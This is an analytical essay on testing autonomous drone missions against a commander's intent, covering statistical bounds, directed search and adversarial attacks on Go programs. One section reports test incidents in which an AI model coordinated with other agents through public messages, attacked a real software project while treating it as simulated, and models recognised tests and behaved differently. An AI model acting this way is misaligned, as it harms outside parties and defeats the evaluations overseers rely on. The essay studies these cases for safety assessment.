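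The same drones can therefore pass one review and fail the other. The drones and their approval are the same over open sea as over the town, but nearly all the harms described so far disappear at sea, where there is no town or air corridor below. Commanders and legal advisers already check individual attacks for civilian harm. With an autonomous weapon, they would have to check every strike the envelope allows, and combinations of strikes, before launch.

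Devitt proposes doing this with an advance control directive, a signed document that sets out mission parameters and the commander's goals and risk preferences. It is modeled on the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients record how they want doctors to treat them if they become unable to decide. A commander would likewise decide in advance for moments when events move too fast for anyone to consult a person.

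Such a document would give a red team something definite to test. Suppose the commander of the twelve drones adds a clause forbidding any drone to fire near the hospital's last working power supply once the other two are down. The team runs the mission again and finds that the hospital keeps its power, but a launcher beside that supply survives and closes the corridor. The commander can then decide before signing whether keeping the hospital powered matters more than keeping the corridor open.

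The medical model also shows the weakness of the idea. A patient may write a careful directive and then fall ill in a way it doesn't mention. A commander's directive has the same problem, and the enemy will try to create situations it doesn't cover.

Time is the other obstacle. US commanders wanted to hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, and no staff could spend a day on each. A force could instead review a standard envelope for a type of mission and list the facts the result depends on, such as the position of the power lines and the absence of relief flights. Before each launch, staff would check only those facts and repeat the search if one had changed. This resembles the reuse of approvals in the counter-drone memo, but the approval would cover a place as well as a machine.

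### Do limits amount to human control?

Much of this depends on whether a commander who sets limits and launches a weapon is still in control of it. Wood argued in 2025 that limits set in advance are a form of human control. On this view, a person who decides where, when and against what a weapon may act has exercised judgment over its use of force, even if nobody watches each strike. Commanders have always had to control some things this way. After a crew fires a long-range missile, for example, their control usually consists of the choices they made before firing.

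The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Even when a boundary on a map limits where such a weapon can strike, its user does not know what will trigger a strike inside that area, or exactly when and where it will happen.

The two positions overlap more than this suggests, since the ICRC would also limit the area, time and targets of the autonomous weapons it would permit. They differ over weapons that behave unpredictably within those limits. The twelve-drone example supports the ICRC's position. The commander controlled where the drones flew and how many missiles they fired, but not whether the hospital kept its power, because no limit covered it.

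Wood's view is much stronger for a small mission. If a weapon can attack only warships, for one hour, in a stretch of sea with no other traffic, there is little left to predict, and the limits control nearly everything a commander would care about. A ban on unpredictable weapons would also need a threshold, because no weapon is perfectly predictable and the same weapon may be predictable at sea but not over a town. Searching the envelope before launch could help both sides by showing a commander what the limits fail to control and giving regulators some evidence of how predictable a weapon is in a particular setting.

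Governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to draft a text, and the governments left open whether it will be legally binding.

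## Statistical limits on what a clean search shows

Suppose a red team runs the twelve-drone mission 10,000 times in a simulator, drawing the weather, the traffic and the enemy's moves at random each time, and the intent judge finds no violation. The commander will want to know the residual risk, the probability of harm that remains after testing and fixing. Under certain assumptions, the clean runs put an upper limit on this risk, though no number of them can prove that it is zero.

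Let p be the probability that a single run defeats the intent. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n of them come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually ask how high p could be before a clean record became implausible, and draw the line at 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If 10,000 runs turn up no violations of the commander's intent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is 0.0003 per mission. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in twenty sets of 10,000 runs would be clean. At a rate of 0.0003, a force that flew the mission 5,000 times would see 1.5 violations on average. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

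The true rate may be far lower, but the runs can't show how much lower. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that plain sampling will almost always find zero events whether the rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software, which is commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testers running 10,000 copies in parallel would still wait an average of 114 years for a single failure.

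The method is still impractical if engineers fix faults as they appear. Butler and Finelli fitted a standard model to one program's record of faults and found that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Engineers find and remove the large faults early, leaving the small ones. In the paper's data from a command and control system, a nearly twelvefold increase in total testing time raised the average time to the next failure less than fourfold.

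They also give a simple rule for software that has never failed. An observer who starts with no opinion about the software and watches it run for t hours without failure should give it even odds of surviving another t hours. More generally, the chance of surviving a further s hours is t / (t + s). If we count missions instead of hours, 10,000 clean runs give a two-in-three chance that the next 5,000 missions will all go well. The 3/n ceiling is more pessimistic because it is the highest failure rate that is still plausible after those runs. At that rate, the chance would be 22 percent.

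A mission red team has an easier task than Butler and Finelli's engineers. A commander rarely needs a one-in-a-billion guarantee, and Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than civil ones because protection from the enemy also matters. A simulator can also run faster than real time. If it runs the six-hour mission in one minute, a thousand computers can finish three million runs in about two days. It is harder to establish that those runs resemble the missions the drones will fly.

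### Adding what people already believe

The usual reply to these infeasibility results is that engineers don't start from complete ignorance, because they know how similar systems have performed and how carefully they built this one. Bayesian statistics combines such beliefs with test results. But it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing begins, and hardly anyone can justify one.

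*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that conservative Bayesian inference requires assessors to state only the partial beliefs they can defend. The method then uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer among all those that fit these beliefs.

Suppose engineers are 90 percent sure, from earlier missions with similar drones, that the rate of harm is at most 1 in 100,000, and they want to claim that it is below 1 in 10,000. The least favourable prior places the 90 percent at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 10 percent just above 1 in 10,000. After 10,000 clean runs, they can be about 96 percent confident in the claim. Without any prior belief, they would need 30,000 clean runs under the 3/n rule to support the same claim with 95 percent confidence.

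Most of that 96 percent came from what the engineers believed before the tests. If they had started at 50 percent, the same runs would have brought them to only 71. Littlewood and Strigini make the same objection to strong priors in general. To claim a median of a million hours between failures after a thousand hours of testing, an assessor essentially has to believe it already. They also doubt that a good track record can justify such a belief. If a development method has succeeded in all of n past projects, an observer who began with no opinion should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1) / (n + 2), which is 86 percent after five successes.

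The method's main value for a commander may be that it forces someone to write the prior belief down, where others can challenge it.

### Why a directed search gives no ceiling

Adaptive stress testing and searches for harmful policies can find failures far faster than random runs, but the 3/n formula doesn't apply to their clean results, because it holds only for runs drawn with the same probabilities as real missions. A directed search chooses each run in light of earlier ones, so it could make 2,000 runs around one transformer and never try the decoys. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that an optimiser can find behaviour too rare to matter in practice, and can miss common behaviour by searching in the wrong place or getting stuck.

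A team can test its search by planting gaps in the envelope and counting how many the search finds. If it finds all of 30 planted gaps, the 3/n rule suggests that it misses at most about one in ten gaps of that sort. The search may do worse on gaps that nobody thought of planting.

Importance sampling can turn some directed searches into an estimate. The team deliberately makes suspicious conditions more common, then gives each run a weight to correct for it. If p(x) is the real probability of run x and q(x) is its probability in the altered simulation, the estimated rate of harm is

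(1/n) ∑ p(x) / q(x), summed over the harmful runs.

In the invented search on the drone mission, the three parking choices that led to a blackout had chances of 1 in 20, 1 in 20 and 1 in 50, or 1 in 20,000 together. A plain sample of 1,000 runs would have only a 5 percent chance of including such a blackout. Suppose the team raises each of the three chances to one half. About 125 of 1,000 runs now end in a blackout, and each has a weight of

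(1/20 ÷ 1/2) × (1/20 ÷ 1/2) × (1/50 ÷ 1/2) = 0.0004.

The estimate is 125 × 0.0004 / 1,000, which gives back 1 in 20,000.

This works only if the altered simulation can produce every kind of harmful run. The power company's repairs, for example, make a blackout possible with only two badly parked launchers. If the team left those repairs out, its estimate would be about a third of the true rate. Focusing on the hospital also leaves fewer runs for everything else. Launchers would avoid all three places in only about 125 of the 1,000 runs, compared with 884 in a plain sample, so the team would learn much less about harms unrelated to parking.

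The method also needs p(x) and q(x) for each run. Adaptive stress testing supplies p(x), but a search that always goes after the most promising run has no usable q(x). Work on language models shows how hard it is to build a good sampler. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tested methods for drawing realistic examples of a rare behaviour, and none was both efficient and faithful to how the behaviour occurs. No earlier training method beat the simple baseline of collecting genuine examples by brute force and fine-tuning the model on them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) moves the search into the model's internal activations, because text consists of separate words and can't change in small steps.

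### Counting kinds of behaviour seen only once

After a clean search, a commander may also wonder how many of the drones' possible behaviors it missed. Ecologists face a similar question when they sample insects in a forest and want to know how many species they missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. Each distinct path through the program counts as a species.

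The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input reveals a new species is

U ≈ f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and n is the number of inputs. The idea is that species seen once are the best guide to those not seen at all. If many paths have turned up only once, there are probably many more just beyond reach.

Böhme ran a fuzzer on a widely used program for reading images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was 7 in a million. Twelve hours later, after 124.8 million inputs, 95 such paths remained and the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million. No input had crashed the program. Since a crash would have counted as a new path, 0.8 in a million was also an upper estimate of the chance that the next input would cause a crash.

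For the drones, the team could sort its 10,000 runs by which targets the drones hit, which supplies survived and how long the corridor stayed open. If 40 combinations appear exactly once, the chance that the next run will show a new one is about 0.4 percent. This is more than ten times the 3/n ceiling because it covers every new kind of behaviour, most of which would be harmless. A commander can still use the estimate, since it means that in about one mission in 250 the drones will do something nobody has examined.

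The estimate depends heavily on how the team sorts the runs. If the team recorded only whether the hospital had power and whether the corridor opened, there would be at most four kinds of run. Probably none would appear exactly once, so the estimate would be zero.

Böhme adds that the estimate covers only inputs the fuzzer can generate. The fuzzer also learns during a run, which breaks the assumption of random sampling. Ten minutes into one run, Böhme's method predicted that the tests would cover 71.7 percent of the program's statements five minutes later. The fuzzer had found a new region by then, and the actual figure was 83.3 percent. Later forecasts were much closer, but red teams worry about sudden discoveries like this one.

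### Forecasting from the worst cases

Jones and colleagues try to predict failures that a small test has not yet shown. A language model's answers vary, so a request for instructions to make a poison may fail a thousand times and then succeed. They call the probability that a given request produces the bad behaviour its "elicitation probability". Most of the risk comes from the few requests where this probability is highest.

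Those top values grow in a regular way as the number of requests increases. For each request with elicitation probability p, Jones and colleagues compute a score

ψ = −log(−log p),

and find that the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

The same calculation could apply to the drones' starting situations. Suppose, with invented figures, that the worst of 100 situations leads to harm in 0.1 percent of runs and the worst of 1,000 leads to harm in 1 percent. The line then predicts about 5 percent for the worst of 10,000 and 13 percent for the worst of 100,000. A commander who saw only the first 1,000 situations would underestimate the worst of the 100,000 more than tenfold.

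In tests on Anthropic's models, Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86 percent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent across all their test sizes. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, while a simpler method that assumed a bell curve did so 72 percent of the time.

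A factor of ten is a wide margin of error when lives depend on the result, but a clean test with no forecast gives a commander even less information. The bigger obstacle is the number of simulation runs required. Testers can read the probability of a given answer directly from a language model, but with a drone simulator, measuring a rate of 0.1 percent takes several thousand runs for each of 1,000 situations. The method also assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same source, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they differ.

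### Where the assumptions fail in open-ended operations

All these methods describe the conditions that the team sampled. Littlewood and Strigini stress that reliability belongs to a program in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to carry a figure from one environment to another. If the simulator has no relief pilots, three million runs are as uninformative about them as ten. (Simulator errors can also make the figure too high, by adding harms that could not really happen.)

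The runs also have to be independent. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a set of hacking challenges 122 times with live internet access. Thubron reports in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents taking the test, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and followed the instructions. Runs that look separate may therefore share a cause, and so may real missions. If enemy crews discover that they can hold drones over the corridor by flashing a radar, they could cause a violation every day until somebody notices, instead of the expected 1.5.

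Testing each system separately does not solve this. Littlewood and Strigini report that even programs written by different teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so a second kind of drone offers less protection than its own test record suggests. If the two kinds fly together, each also becomes part of the other's environment, which separate tests leave out.

A judge who misses violations raises the ceiling. If the judge misses a share m of them at random, the ceiling becomes

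3 / (n (1 − m)).

At the rates inferred earlier for language models judging the law of war, 10,000 clean runs would give an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.00036 with a checklist and 0.00048 without one, which is a modest correction. The problem is more serious if the judge always misses the same kind of harm, such as a closed corridor in which nobody fired, because no number of runs will reveal it.

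Changes to the software can make the earlier runs worthless. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can do unlimited damage, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be to run the new version for a long time. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes ways to keep using earlier evidence after a change if assessors can defend the assumption that the new version is an improvement. That assumption is hard to defend for commander's intent. In the case of the more accurate missiles, the update improved the drones by every ordinary measure but put the hospital in danger.

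### Systems that recognise a test

A clean search also means little if the system behaves differently when tested. Modern language models often notice tests. In an April 2026 experiment described by AISI, an agent in a sealed test environment identified the institute by name and worked out the identity of one of its human operators, despite measures to prevent this.

Models can also make the opposite mistake. In the July incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project that had nothing to do with its task. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI found the model often justified continuing by reasoning that real targets were simulated. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models.

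*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes 100 simulated scenarios that AISI then built to test whether eight recent models would attack outsiders. In October 2026, AISI reported that newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested. The lower rate may come from better behaviour, recognising the test, or both.

*SayDo* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that control simulated robots. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39 percent of the others. This doesn't prove that suspicion made the model more careful, since the two sets of episodes may have differed in other ways. In one episode where a model seemed to suspect a test, it reasoned that the right answer was probably to refuse, but then took the dangerous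 action.

More realistic tests reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared handcrafted tests of GPT-5.2 with simulations of ordinary use. The model showed signs of recognising a test far more often in the handcrafted tests than in real use, but in the simulations the rate stayed within 2.6 times that of real use. A red team could likewise build its test missions from the logs of real ones. The danger is greater if a language model plans the mission than if a small network only turns radar readings into steering commands. Such a network cannot recognise a test as such, though it may react to simulated radar noise that is too clean.

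### An enemy who looks for the rare case

The ceiling also assumes that rare conditions stay rare, but an enemy who understands the drones can park launchers beside the hospital's supplies every time.

The best-documented example comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, would have had an almost perfect record against ordinary opponents. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained a second program to beat it. The attacker played badly by normal standards, but it got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group. KataGo did not detect the danger to the ring until it had lost the whole ring. A person learned the method and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several of the strongest Go programs.

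KataGo's developer added such positions to its training, and the updated program defended well against the original attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested whether this and other defences would hold against a fresh search in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For one of their defences, they alternately trained an attacker and retrained the program to resist it, over nine rounds.

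| Defence | Fresh attack | Games won by the attacker | Attacker's computing, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known trick positions | Retrained version of the ring attack | 92% | 8% |
| Training on known trick positions | New trick in which KataGo gives away two stones | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final retrained attacker | 90% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New attacker that never saw the earlier rounds | 81% | under 5% |

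Before the retraining, the ring attack in the first row won no games against the defended program. The nine-round program lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had already faced. A red team that tested either program against old attacks would have reported a nearly clean result, but a new attacker would soon have beaten it.

Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's neural network with one of a different design. The ring attack still worked, so they suspect the cause lies in how Go programs learn by playing against themselves.

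The defences did help somewhat. Attacks generally became less effective when the defended program examined more positions before each move, and the final attacker in the nine-round experiment won only 42 percent of games at the highest setting. These attackers could also query KataGo as often as they liked, which an enemy may not be able to do with the drones' software. But the person who beat several programs by hand showed that an attack found on one system can work on others, so an enemy might be able to develop an attack using only a captured drone of a similar type.

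When a red team repeats its search after a patch, it should use a new attacker as well as the old ones, and report how much time and computing power the search took. For example, reporting that a week of searching on a hundred computers found nothing makes a claim about how much effort an enemy would need. This is more honest than reporting a probability, because nobody can say how often an enemy will try.

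### Narrowing the claim

A narrower mission envelope makes a clean result easier to interpret, because the tests can cover more of what the system might do. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that engineers should design for this from the start. They say accurate reliability analysis is practical only if few components interact and their failures affect one another in simple ways.

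Butler and Finelli calculate that a system needs much less testing if it receives inputs less often. The system that needed 1.14 million years of testing received ten inputs a second. With one input an hour, the same guarantee would take about 32 years, and with one a month it would take 16 days, assuming each test still took a tenth of a second. They warn that slower systems usually need longer for each input, so these figures are best cases.

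Shortening the drone mission lowers the ceiling on the failure rate per mission, but not for the same total flight time. With 60,000 hours of simulated flight, the team can run the six-hour mission 10,000 times or a one-hour mission 60,000 times. The ceiling falls from 0.0003 to 0.00005 per mission, but if the commander flies six short missions in an afternoon, the total is back at 0.0003. Shorter missions help because an officer can check between flights how many power lines the hospital has left, and so has a chance to stop a harm that takes three strikes before it is complete.

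Cutting the number of permitted actions can help much more. If there are 20 possible targets and ten missiles, the drones can attack in about 670 billion sequences. With two missiles there are 380, and the team can test every one under thousands of conditions. Two strikes also can't black out the hospital, although a surviving launcher would still keep the corridor closed.

The last measure is to have the drones stop the mission when conditions leave the range the team tested. The envelope might require them to return to base if the wind exceeds 15 metres per second, more than five radars appear, or a relief flight enters the area. The clean result then has to cover only what happens inside that range.

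Much depends on how reliably the drones detect that conditions have left the tested range. If this happens in one mission in 100 and the software misses one such change in ten, one mission in 1,000 continues under untested conditions, which is more than three times the 0.0003 ceiling from the tests. The software can react only to things it measures. An enemy who knows the rule could also switch on a sixth radar to send the drones home.

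Commanders can also expand the range gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* describes "confidence bootstrapping" for driverless cars, in which operators begin with a limited deployment and extend it as failure-free experience builds up. For the drones, the first missions might fly over open country with two missiles, and later ones might fly closer to the town. The real flights would add little to the statistics at first, because 20 missions without harm give a ceiling of about 14 percent on the rate of harm. They would help more by showing the team what its simulator had left out.
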